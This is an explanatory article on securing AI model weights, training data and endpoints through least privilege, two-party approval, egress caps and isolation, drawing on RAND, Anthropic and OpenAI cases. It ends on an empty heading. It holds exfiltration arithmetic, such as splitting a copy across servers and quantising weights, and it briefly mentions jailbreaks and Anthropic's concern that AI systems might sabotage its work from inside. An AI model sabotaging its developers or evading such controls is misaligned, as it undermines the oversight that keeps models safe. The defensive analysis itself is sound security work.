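# Protecting AI Models and Training Data with Limited Privileges, Rate Limits and Isolation

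## What does it mean to treat an AI system as a crown jewel?

The trained AI model behind a chatbot is a set of very large files of numbers called weights. A training program sets the weights by running an enormous body of text, images or other examples, called the training data, through the model and adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. The developer then loads the weights onto servers and opens an endpoint, a network address where the model accepts requests and returns answers.

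Thieves and saboteurs have reasons to target AI models and their training data. A rival company could save years of work by stealing them, and a criminal or a foreign intelligence service could run a powerful model with its safeguards removed. No organisation can guard everything it owns to the highest standard, because strict protection costs money and slows people down. Security teams therefore choose a few crown jewels, the assets whose theft, corruption or loss would do the most harm, and protect them more strictly. For an AI system, this can mean limiting who and what can reach the asset, capping how fast requests or data can flow, and cutting the asset off from other networks.

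### Where the idea comes from

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, defines Crown Jewels Analysis in its *Systems Engineering Guide* (2014) as a process for finding the computer assets most critical to an organisation's mission. The guide argues that defences that rely entirely on keeping the adversary out usually fail, citing the Maginot Line, so the mission must be able to continue with intruders already inside the network. Hardening every component to that standard would cost far too much, so the analysis identifies the few that need it.

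Analysts interview people at four layers of the organisation and draw a dependency map. Senior leaders name the objectives, managers name the tasks each objective needs, operators name the information each task needs, and technical staff name the machines and software that supply it. For every link, the analysts judge whether the higher item would fail, degrade, need a workaround or carry on as normal if the lower one failed. Anyone can then use the map to see which objective would fail if a given machine broke. *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Kertzner, Carter and Hahn, 2022) gives the example of an electricity supplier that loses the gateway between its office network and its control network. Operators can no longer monitor distribution, and the safe supply of power suffers. Few executives would name a gateway as their most precious asset. Much of the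 reason for drawing the map is to find such dependencies, because often no single person understands them all (Kertzner, Carter and Hahn, 2022).

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) warned that whoever broke through to the weights would hold "the crown jewels of an AI organization's work". This use differs somewhat from MITRE's, in which a crown jewel is something whose failure stops the mission. When weights are stolen, the thief takes a copy, the original keeps answering customers, and the owner may notice nothing. A laboratory that ran MITRE's analysis with "keep the service running" as its only objective might well rank its power supply above the secrecy of its weights. For the analysis to identify that secrecy as critical, the laboratory has to include "nobody else runs this model" among its objectives. A laboratory also cannot fight through a theft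 as a power company fights through an outage, because it cannot recall the copy. By RAND's count, one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly.

### Theft, tampering and misuse

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that security engineers still draw on, divides violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. Stealing weights or private training data is unauthorised release. Altering the weights is unauthorised modification, and so is planting examples in the training data so that the model learns something its developer never intended. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that a saboteur may be able to change information without being able to read it. The third kind of violation, denial of use, is an ordinary outage.

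Misuse is harder to fit into this scheme. A customer with a valid account may ask the model for help with a crime, or collect its answers to train a competing model (distillation), without breaking into anything. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated the general problem when they wrote that the biggest complication in a shared, remotely accessed computer is that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user.

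A control that works well against one of these harms can be useless against another. A cap on outgoing data does not hinder a saboteur, who needs to send data in. Giving staff read-only access to the training data makes tampering harder but leaves copying just as easy. RAND's report covers the theft, copying and mimicry of weights. It acknowledges tampering and misuse of the endpoint as problems but does not cover them, and it omits poisoned training data from its list of attacks because poisoning is less likely to help anyone steal weights. A laboratory could therefore score well on RAND's scale and still train its next model on data that an outsider had poisoned.

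### Three assets with different weak points

The weights, training data and endpoint are parts of the same system, but attackers want different things from each part, and so do the people who work with it.

| | Weights | Training data | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker gains | The whole model, free of safeguards and monitoring | Private records; with write access, influence over what the next model learns | Answers, within the developer's safeguards; in bulk, material for an imitation |
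| Size | Terabytes for a frontier model | Often terabytes, from many sources | A small message each way per request |
| Who needs it | Many programs use the weights; few people need to read them in full | Many people and programs, both reading and writing | Every customer |
| Must it face the internet? | No, but the servers that run the model must answer requests from outside | Partly, since much of it comes from the web | Yes |

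A model's weights hold the results of all the work and money that went into training it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since superseded. A thief avoids that cost and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, but might work that out from the weights. The defender has two advantages. The files are so large that copying them takes time and leaves traces. Hardly anyone needs to read the weights directly, even though the model uses them for every answer, so the developer can put a restrictive program between people and the weights without stopping most work.

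Training data may be just as large; RAND repeats a rumour of more than 10 terabytes for GPT-4. But developers scrape much of it from public sites or buy it from brokers who also sell to others, and protecting a copy of data anyone can download achieves little. The part that deserves protection is the data nobody else holds, such as customer records or examples written by paid experts. For an ordinary company that adapts a freely published model, this private data, rather than the model, may be the crown jewel. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once its weights are public.

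The endpoint differs from both because exposure is its purpose. Disconnecting it would protect it perfectly and end the business.

The crown-jewel approach is poorly suited to another kind of asset, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these. Some can be explained in a few sentences and leaked in a conversation at a party. Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, but a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the computing power and engineers to use it. The paper warns that organisations might not be able to rely on guarding just a few crown jewels, because the most valuable ideas are often the easiest to pass on. Picking out a handful of assets works when they are stored in particular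 places, as weights are, but much less well when they are spread across chat messages, shared code and people's memories.

### Three controls

Least privilege was the first of the three controls to be clearly defined. Saltzer and Schroeder held that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Under this rule, an engineer who maintains the servers can restart the model but cannot copy its weights. The rule limits the damage from both accidents and malice. If a privilege is misused, investigators need to examine only the programs that held it. Current practice adds a time limit, so access lapses when the task ends. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended mechanisms that need two keys, like a bank's safe-deposit box. Two-party control applies that idea to staff by requiring a second person to approve sensitive requests.

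Two kinds of rate limit are easily confused. A query rate limit caps what a caller may ask of an endpoint. For example, a developer might allow each account a fixed number of requests a minute. An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected network. The servers that hold the weights might be able to send out enough data for text answers, but far too little to move terabytes quickly. Both limits slow an attacker down. Saltzer and Schroeder's discussion of "work factor", the effort of getting round a defence compared with the attacker's resources, shows why that can be useful. The time needed to guess a password, for example, depends on how fast guesses are allowed. A password of four letters has 456,976 possibilities. Somebody who types one guess every five seconds needs about 26 days to try them all, while a computer that tests a million a second needs less than half a second.

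Experts disagree about whether this reasoning applies to model weights. Some of those RAND consulted said that limits on the output of systems with access to the weights would be incredibly useful and would barely disturb legitimate users. Others thought such limits would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

Isolation means separating a system from other networks so that only listed connections are possible. A laboratory might keep an unreleased model on machines that can exchange data with only one storage system. The most extreme form is an air gap, which allows no outside connection. MITRE's guide recommends combining isolation with least privilege by separating critical functions from the rest and giving each compartment only the access it needs.

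None of these controls fully protects all three assets. Isolation suits stored weights very well, but it would make an endpoint useless because customers couldn't reach it. Even RAND's strictest benchmark, which keeps weights on a completely isolated network, makes an exception for the copies in production use. An egress limit works best where legitimate traffic is tiny compared with the asset, as on a server that holds terabytes of weights and sends out text. It works much less well for training data, which researchers may need to move in bulk for their normal work, so a cap tight enough to stop a thief could stop them too. A query rate limit restrains customers at the endpoint but not an employee who can already open the files. Least privilege applies everywhere inside the organisation, but it cannot take away customers' ability to query the model, which is what they pay for.

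### How strong an attacker?

How much of each control an organisation needs depends on which attackers it expects to face. RAND defined five classes of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and matched each with a security level (SL1 to SL5). A system at SL3, for example, should withstand attackers from OC1 to OC3.

| Level | Whom it is meant to stop | Resources for one operation |
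|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for an easy opening | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access |
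| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | About 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | OC5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states | About 1,000 specialists, years of work, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure built over decades |

RAND describes SL1 to SL4 systems as ones that "can likely thwart" their attackers, or most of them, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet build an SL5 system. Protection against insiders starts only at SL3, so a company that stops at SL2 has made no particular provision against its own staff, even though RAND counts them among the biggest remaining risks at SL2.

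To build the scale, RAND searched the literature and interviewed about 30 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and frontier AI companies. It compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Most had precedents in real attacks. For a few, RAND relied on experts who thought the method was likely to emerge or said it had already been used out of public view.

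The experts then rated how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with only basic defences. The published scores approximate the middle of the experts' opinions and are not calculated averages. RAND generally assigned a defence against an attack to the lowest security level at which the attack scored above 1 for the matching class of attacker. Eight attacks scored 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for state agencies, so some costly measures appear only at SL4 and SL5.

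The levels are therefore benchmarks based on expert judgment, not on tests in which teams of the stated size and budget tried to break into five real systems. RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed profoundly about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also gives reasons to suspect that the feasibility scores are too low, mainly that the most capable attackers' operations seldom become public.

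Outsiders nonetheless use the scale to guess where companies stand. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the security of frontier AI companies at broadly SL3, which is not meant to stop a nation-state. *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that most frontier laboratories were between finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. It adds that none of this is publicly stated.

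## Who should be able to reach the weights, the code and the research?

A laboratory can keep most of its staff away from the weights, but some need access to load new models onto servers, move them between data centres and repair damaged files. Applying least privilege to these people means deciding how much access each one gets, for how long, and who else has to agree. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has publicly described how it does this.

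### One request, step by step

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the company switched on when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) belongs to Anthropic's own scale and is not the same as RAND's SL3. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, state a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

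An engineer who needs to copy a model to a new group of servers must use a laptop that Anthropic manages, because no other device can log in to the systems that contain weights. Someone who steals her password therefore can't log in from their own computer. Her laptop also runs only software on an approved list. Anthropic says this restriction blocks less sophisticated malware, but a more skilled attacker might hide malicious code inside an approved program.

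Next she uses the security key. It works only with the genuine site's address, so an attacker who captures her password through a fake login page still cannot log in. The key shows that someone holding it is present, but not what that person intends. An intruder who already controls her laptop could wait until she has logged in and then act in her name.

The written reason lets the approver compare the request with the requester's actual work, and it leaves investigators a record if the weights later turn up somewhere else. It blocks nothing on its own, since a thief can also type "moving the model to new servers".

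Requiring a second person's approval gives the most protection. A dishonest employee has to persuade a colleague, and an intruder who has taken over one account needs access to a second. The requirement gives no protection against two employees who work together or an intruder who controls both accounts.

Careless approvers may be a more common problem than corrupt ones. Anthropic has seen something similar with Claude Code, its programming agent, which usually asks the user before it runs a command that the user has not allowed in advance. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that this check seemed weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Users had probably stopped being careful because almost none of the commands turned out to be malicious. Requests for weights are presumably much rarer than an agent's commands, and approvers may take them more seriously,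 but approvers who have only seen honest requests have had little practice at refusing.

Automatic expiry removes permissions that people no longer need but nobody remembers to revoke. It also limits how long a stolen login works. According to the February 2026 report, cloud accounts with high privileges must log in again every hour. But at ten gigabits a second, a thief could copy a terabyte in a little over 13 minutes, so expiry has to be combined with a cap on outgoing data. Anthropic also refuses sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even when the login is valid, and blocks attempts to write weights to storage outside its own perimeter.

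These controls depend on the security of the software that approves access. An attacker who can change its code, or who administers the cloud accounts it runs on, could get access without giving a reason or getting a colleague's approval. Anthropic therefore applies a version of the two-person rule to code. Some changes to the repositories that hold weights and security software need additional reviews, every change must be cryptographically signed, and particular teams own the critical parts. In an October 2024 plan that is still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) aims to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights, so that nobody would hold standing access that an attacker could steal.

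When Anthropic announced ASL-3, its list of remaining work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". An attacker who finds an exception doesn't need approval. Neither does an attacker who exploits a flaw in the servers that run the model and reads the weights from memory, because this involves no access request.

### The insiders Anthropic leaves out

ASL-3 aims to protect the weights against criminal groups, corporate spies, terrorists and employees classed as "basic" insiders, but not against "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic's 2025 document defines a basic insider as someone with no permanent or temporary access to the systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access.

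The labels are misleading because they depend on access, not skill. A skilled hacker in the sales department counts as a basic insider, and any engineer who can request the weights counts as a sophisticated one. Read literally, the footnote excludes everyone entitled to use the two-party procedure. The procedure may well hinder such a person, but Anthropic does not promise that it will be enough. RAND's SL3 is more demanding on this point, since it includes insiders with real access among the attackers a system should withstand.

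Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. At this level, the company worried mainly that people with modest training would use a model to make biological or chemical weapons. That danger grows when many people can use a model without safeguards, which Anthropic thought more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. (A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets round the safeguards.) Few employees would be capable of stealing the weights, so in the company's view they added little to the risk. Its other main worry was that AI systems might sabotage its work from inside, which would not require theft.

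The first argument has a weakness. A single employee who posted the weights on the internet would give everybody a model without safeguards, so the small number of possible thieves does not limit how many people could benefit. The argument also covers only catastrophic misuse, and a rival company or a foreign government still has just as much reason to recruit an engineer.

### What the current policy requires

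Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, contains no fixed list of security controls. Anthropic says it found lists of required controls too rigid when planning for more capable models. It promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, though it says the specifics may change. It also promises to keep its practice in line with its periodic risk reports or report noteworthy changes. Anthropic says it uses two-party control and would therefore have to account for dropping it, but the policy does not oblige the company to keep that control in its present form.

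Anthropic's risk reports show that it has kept two-party approval so far. In February 2026, it wrote that a second employee must approve requests for model weights and other sensitive resources, and it removed part of that description from the public version for safety reasons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, found two-party approval among ten controls in the next report, with sophisticated insiders still out of scope. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but redacted the caveats without saying which six controls they applied to, so outside readers cannot tell whether two-party approval has a known weakness. However, a published list of weaknesses would help a thief.

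The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. They apply when AI systems can replace a company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. A developer should then be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use it to cause a catastrophe, and the restrictions should apply even to the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own. At that point, it plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. That should catch some insiders, but it can prevent the theft of weights only if somebody reads the alert before the copy is complete.

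### How many people should hold access?

The experts RAND consulted for its 2024 report disagreed about how many people a laboratory can allow to access its weights. Some wanted to limit the number to the low tens.

The risk of theft grows with the number of people who have access. For illustration, we can assume that an attacker has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance each year of bribing or hacking each of them. The chance of getting at least one person is then about 2% if 20 people have access and 63% if 1,000 do. Under a two-party rule, the attacker needs two people, and the chance falls to about 1 in 5,000 for the group of 20 but only to 26% for the group of 1,000. Two-party control therefore helps far more when few people have access. The two-party figures are also too optimistic, because the chances are not independent in practice. An employee who has been bribed may recruit a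 friend.

Limiting access to a very small group is difficult because many people's work involves the model. RAND therefore proposes that, starting at SL3, people use the weights through copy-resistant interfaces, programs that carry out permitted operations on the weights without handing them over. A researcher could test the model by sending it questions through the interface and getting text back. To train it further, a researcher could submit examples and settings, and the interface would run the job where the weights are stored and return the scores. Hundreds of people could work this way while only the few who maintain the interface could reach the weight files. Anthropic's October 2024 plan similarly promises researchers easy-to-use tools "without direct access to model weights".

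This arrangement suits some research badly. People who study how a model works internally need to look at the numbers inside it. If the interface let them view any portion, a thief could request one portion after another and reassemble the whole file. The interface therefore has to limit how much each person can read in total, as well as which kinds of operation they can run. The interface's code also becomes a target, since one flaw could expose the files to every user.

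An interface of this kind does not stop people from using the model when they shouldn't. In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview. They had access to that model for about two weeks, and Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of finding out. They used a powerful model without permission, but they never reached the weights, so they could not copy it.

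### Staff at the cloud companies

A laboratory that rents its computers must also consider what the people who run them can access. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Claude in their data centres. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent controls, including role-based access, protection against insiders, audit logs and an approval step for model deployments.

A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that this was unlikely to be enough and that Anthropic was probably breaking its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The post reasoned that an AI company's weights are at most as secure as the companies that supply its computers. Anthropic had listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers that ASL-3 should stop, and the cloud companies might have such teams themselves. With a senior executive's backing,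 a team inside Amazon, Google or Microsoft could get almost unlimited physical access to machines that hold the weights, and could alter the records of who had been there. The critic believed that a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

The critic thought such a theft unlikely. In the comments, he put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at around 6%. He objected that Anthropic had made a specific promise it could not keep, though he did not find its choice especially reckless.

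Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied in the comments that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys its models, including the cloud. Another Anthropic employee first answered that the scenario was out of scope because of the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders. The critic objected that hardly any reader would take "insider" to include an executive at another company. If it did, he estimated, the exclusion covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, not the 50 to 100 that he and others had assumed. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

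The employee then clarified that they had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and did not know why the policy instead referred to access to "systems that process model weights". The difference is large because a data-centre technician may be able to reach the machine without being authorised to see what is on it. The employee understood such a technician to count as an attacker whom Anthropic should be able to stop, and had the impression that it could.

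The remaining question was what someone with physical access to the machine could do. Another commenter pointed to Amazon's server design, which gives no Amazon employee a way to read a customer's data. An outside security firm had reviewed the design and found no gaps, the commenter noted. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of getting data out of hardware. He added that Anthropic had published a paper on the protections data centres would need against such attacks, and that most of those protections were not yet standard. Neither side could point to a test on the actual machines, and Anthropic said it could not discuss particular partnerships.

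Anthropic could at least have clarified the policy's wording. The employee offered to push for clearer language in the next version, but in February 2026 Anthropic again defined sophisticated insiders as people who have, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights".

### Code and documents at OpenAI

Weights are a few large files with a short list of legitimate users. Code and internal documents are harder to restrict, because engineers reuse each other's code and need to read it. OpenAI's experience suggests what can happen when one permission gives access to too much.

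OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, according to five people familiar with the company's practices who spoke to Reuters (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). They also said that anyone with access to the repository could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Staff had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

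The sources also said that the repository's complexity may once have deterred some attackers, who had to know where to look because reading all of it would have taken too long. AI agents can now search that much material, which has sharply reduced what Saltzer and Schroeder called the work factor, even where permissions haven't changed. Organisations that have relied on clutter to hide their secrets now need real access rules.

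A criminal case gave these worries more weight. On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department said that federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and charged him with planting a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described by AsiaOne, he also used an AI tool for OpenAI employees to search for internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to find out which company officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. AsiaOne also reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. No court has yet tested these allegations, and his lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

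If the account of the searches is correct, it shows how an internal search tool can weaken least privilege. Many companies let staff open documents that they would never come across by chance, and a tool that answers questions from all of those documents makes them easy to find. Such a tool should return only what the person asking is allowed to read, but this is safe only if those permissions are already sensible. AI agents that inherit an employee's permissions create the same problem on a larger scale.

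OpenAI disputes that its most valuable assets were exposed. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither the model weights nor critical details of the models. OpenAI and one of the sources also said the company had restricted access to sensitive research documents, many of which it had previously kept on the code-hosting site GitHub and the chat service Slack. A spokesperson said the recent actions showed that the security programme was working. According to one source, OpenAI had moved some engineers to security work in August, two months before the arrest.

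The two accounts are partly compatible, because OpenAI could have secured its weights properly and still let much of its staff read about projects they didn't work on. Nothing in the allegations suggests that the engineer tried to reach the weights, and a two-party rule for weight access would not have affected the recorder or the searches.

### Why know-how is harder to lock up

Attackers can steal ideas by placing a recorder in a meeting room. In a RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal or leak algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. The people they consulted rated human spying and exploiting weaknesses in a laboratory's own staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Employees also give secrets away by accident in casual conversations and conference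 talks.

The controls that suit weights do little to protect research insights, which are compact and spread across many places. A laboratory can slow the theft of a multi-terabyte file, but a few lines of code will fit through any connection that can carry the model's answers. Securing one copy of an insight also does nothing to protect the other copies.

Stolen research could save a rival a lot of computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole a year's worth of improvements would need roughly a third of the computing power to get the same result, and one who stole two years' worth would need about an eighth.

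The report's main remedy is compartmentalisation. The laboratory divides its research into areas and gives people access only to those they need, so that few people or devices hold a complete insight. A spy who recruits one researcher then gets only part of an insight. The report defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). Each level adds to the one below and matches one of RAND's five classes of attacker.

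| Level | Attackers it is matched with | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Basic security practice that most companies already know |
| ISL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opening | Established business controls, and the first limits on who needs to know what |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Formal classification of information, formal compartments, a programme to detect insider threats, separated networks and checks on suppliers |
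| ISL4 and ISL5 | Leading state agencies, up to their top-priority operations | Increasingly isolated systems and buildings, vetting of staff to government standards, a compartmentalised supply chain, and limits on remote work, travel and communication |

At the top two levels, the buildings also need shielding so that a nearby spy can't pick up and decode the faint signals electronic equipment gives off. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation. They believe frontier companies could start on ISL3 today without changing beyond recognition.

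An organisation can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of one that protects its weights at the fourth level and its insights only at the second, because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. The levels for insights build on those for weights, so a laboratory that protects its insights must also secure its weights. One reason is that someone who steals the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them.

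Strict compartments make research much less open. At ISL4 or ISL5, a researcher might have to work from one secure building, ask permission to travel and avoid discussing current work with friends at other laboratories. Inside the company, colleagues in other compartments can't reuse a result or spot a mistake in it, and two teams may spend months on the same problem without knowing it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more sharply for insights than for weights. A company can put weights behind an interface without changing most people's working day, whereas protecting ideas means restricting how people talk to each other. The report does not say whether these restrictions are worthwhile, and leaves each organisation to judge which of its insights warrant them.

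Compartments also reduce the number of people who can check what a company is doing. Anthropic's policy relies partly on employees who read the full risk report and can object if the public version leaves out something important. Until July 2026, the policy required the company to show the full report to all staff with regular clearance. It now requires at least 200 readers, and everyone else with regular clearance gets a version with a few redactions. Anthropic said it needed more internal compartmentalisation because some of the material is so sensitive and the company is growing so fast. Having fewer readers makes a leak less likely, but it also reduces the chance that someone will notice an omission and object.

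## Can a cap on outgoing data stop a model from being stolen?

An intruder who gets past a laboratory's access controls still has to move the weights out. The weights are so much larger than the model's answers that a limit on outgoing data (an egress limit) can let the answers through at normal speed while a copy of the model takes days or months. Ryan Greenblatt argued for such limits in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), published by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. If the only cable out of a building can carry 100 gigabytes a day, an attacker who controls every machine inside still can't take more than that. The cap works even if nobody knows who the attacker is or how they got in.

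### Size divided by rate

The shortest possible time for a theft over the network is

time = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave.

File sizes are usually given in bytes and network speeds in bits per second. A byte is eight bits, so two terabytes of weights, a plausible size for a frontier model, is 16 trillion bits.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
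| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

A thief can copy the model overnight at one gigabit per second, but needs half a year at one megabit per second, which gives the laboratory more time to notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes leaks that finish before anyone can intervene, leaks that take days or weeks and give a response team a chance to stop them, and leaks so slow that the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it.

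A laboratory with paying customers can't choose the lowest possible cap, because it also has to send them answers. Suppose a service emits a million tokens per second at about four bytes each. The text alone needs 32 megabits per second, and a thief who had all of that capacity could remove the two terabytes in under six days. Images, audio and video would need far more capacity.

Greenblatt compared a model's size with all the data its servers will ever send out. He predicted that, for a laboratory's most powerful model, this total would probably be no more than a few orders of magnitude larger than the model itself. If a model emits 100 times its own size over a year in service, the connection has to carry one model's worth of data every 3.65 days, or about every nine hours if it emits 1,000 times its size. Greenblatt left open whether a low enough limit would be feasible, but he thought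 that even a looser one might be a substantial obstacle, since the attacker would have to control a large share of the outgoing traffic.

Public estimates of real traffic are rough. *text compression can help secure model weights* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model takes up about a terabyte. On those figures, a cap alone would delay the theft of the model by only about a day. A commenter on the post worked from published figures, including the 8.64 trillion tokens a day that OpenAI handled through its programming interface in October 2025. That is 100 million tokens a second, including the text customers send in. If a tenth of it is output, as the commenter guessed for the industry, and ten data centres share the work, each one emits a million tokens a second, as in the example above. Allowing for growth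 since then, the commenter put both a data centre's daily output and a model's weights at between 1 and 10 terabytes. The post's author largely agreed.

### A cap for each route

Dividing traffic among data centres lets each site have a lower cap than the whole company would need, but this helps the defender only if the thief is confined to one site. An attacker who has broken into many servers can take a different piece of the weights from each and join the pieces afterwards. If 1,000 servers are each capped at one megabit per second, together they can leak a gigabit per second, and the theft again takes 4.4 hours. The cap therefore has to apply to the connection the servers share, and an attacker who can reach several sites has to be slowed at all of them.

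Data also leaves for reasons unrelated to customers. Servers send logs to monitoring systems, researchers collect results, and engineers make backups and load new models onto machines elsewhere. A single cap high enough for the busiest of these uses would be too high to protect the others. A laboratory can instead send answers over a route with a low cap and logs over one with a lower cap, and open a fast route for weights only when somebody has approved a particular transfer. The fast route needs the closest attention, because volume alone can't distinguish a backup of the model from a theft. Engineers will always want an exception to the low caps, since copying weights to a new data centre at 10 megabits per second would take 18.5 days.

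An attacker who used all of a service's capacity would also cut off its customers. One reader of the LessWrong post asked whether someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours, and the author agreed that they would. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can use only the spare capacity, which depends on how much room the laboratory leaves for busy periods. If the service above has a cap of 40 megabits per second and normally uses 32, an attacker could copy out the weights in about 23 days using the remaining eight. When demand halves at night, though, the spare capacity triples to 24 megabits per second. A cap that rose and fell with demand would leave less spare capacity, but it could delay customers' requests when demand rose unexpectedly.

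These delays help only if someone detects the theft and can act before it finishes. A cap that stretches the theft to six days doesn't help a team that needs two weeks to notice unusual traffic. Without a cap, monitoring may raise the alarm only after the copy is complete. *text compression can help secure model weights* therefore relies on the cap to turn an instant theft into one that takes days, and on monitoring to force the thief to go slower still.

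### Smaller answers and smaller models

Compressing the model's answers lets a laboratory lower the cap without serving fewer customers. Text compresses well because much of it is predictable, whereas weights are much harder to compress. A standard program such as gzip reduces text to about a third of its size. A language model can do better because it can assign shorter codes to words it predicts with higher probability. A copy of the model on the other side of the boundary can then recover the original text exactly.

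Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested this kind of compression on real conversations between people and chatbots. According to the LessWrong post, whose author worked on the paper, the open model Mistral-7B reduced the text to 18% of its size, and small add-ons trained for particular subjects reduced it to 9%. At 10%, the service that needed 32 megabits per second would need 3.2, and stealing the two terabytes would take 58 days instead of six. The laboratory would have to run a language model on both sides of the boundary.

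Asking the model to restate its answer as briefly as possible reduced mathematics and programming answers to about 3% of their original size, although customers then get a different text. The most extreme method resembles the game of twenty questions. Claude Haiku, a small model outside the boundary, attempts a problem and then asks ten yes-or-no questions, which the much stronger Claude Opus answers from inside. Opus can simulate Haiku to work out what it will ask, so only the ten one-bit answers have to cross the boundary. This closed between 23% and 72% of the gap between Haiku and Opus on easier tests and between 7% and 38% on harder ones. The post describes the method as not ready for production, and on some of the easier tests Haiku did nearly as well when it answered its own questions.

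Thieves can also compress the weights, since they don't need them in their original form. A model that stores each weight in 16 bits can usually run with four, with some loss of quality. This makes the file a quarter of the size and would cut the 58 days to about two weeks. A laboratory that calculates its cap from the size of its stored files will therefore overestimate how long a theft would take.

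Under the same cap, a smaller model takes less time to steal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes frontier weights as "hundreds of GB or more". At a megabit per second, 300 gigabytes would take 28 days to send, while a 20-gigabyte model would take less than two.

A cap on outgoing data may be no use to ordinary companies. Many of them adapt a freely published model by training a small add-on, called an adapter, on their private data. The adapter is the only part worth stealing, and it can be as small as 10 to 200 megabytes. The LessWrong post describes a team whose use of AI sends out about 0.7 gigabytes a day. At that rate, a thief could copy out the adapter in roughly 20 minutes to eight hours. Such a company has to rely mainly on limiting who can read the adapter file.

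### What Anthropic has deployed

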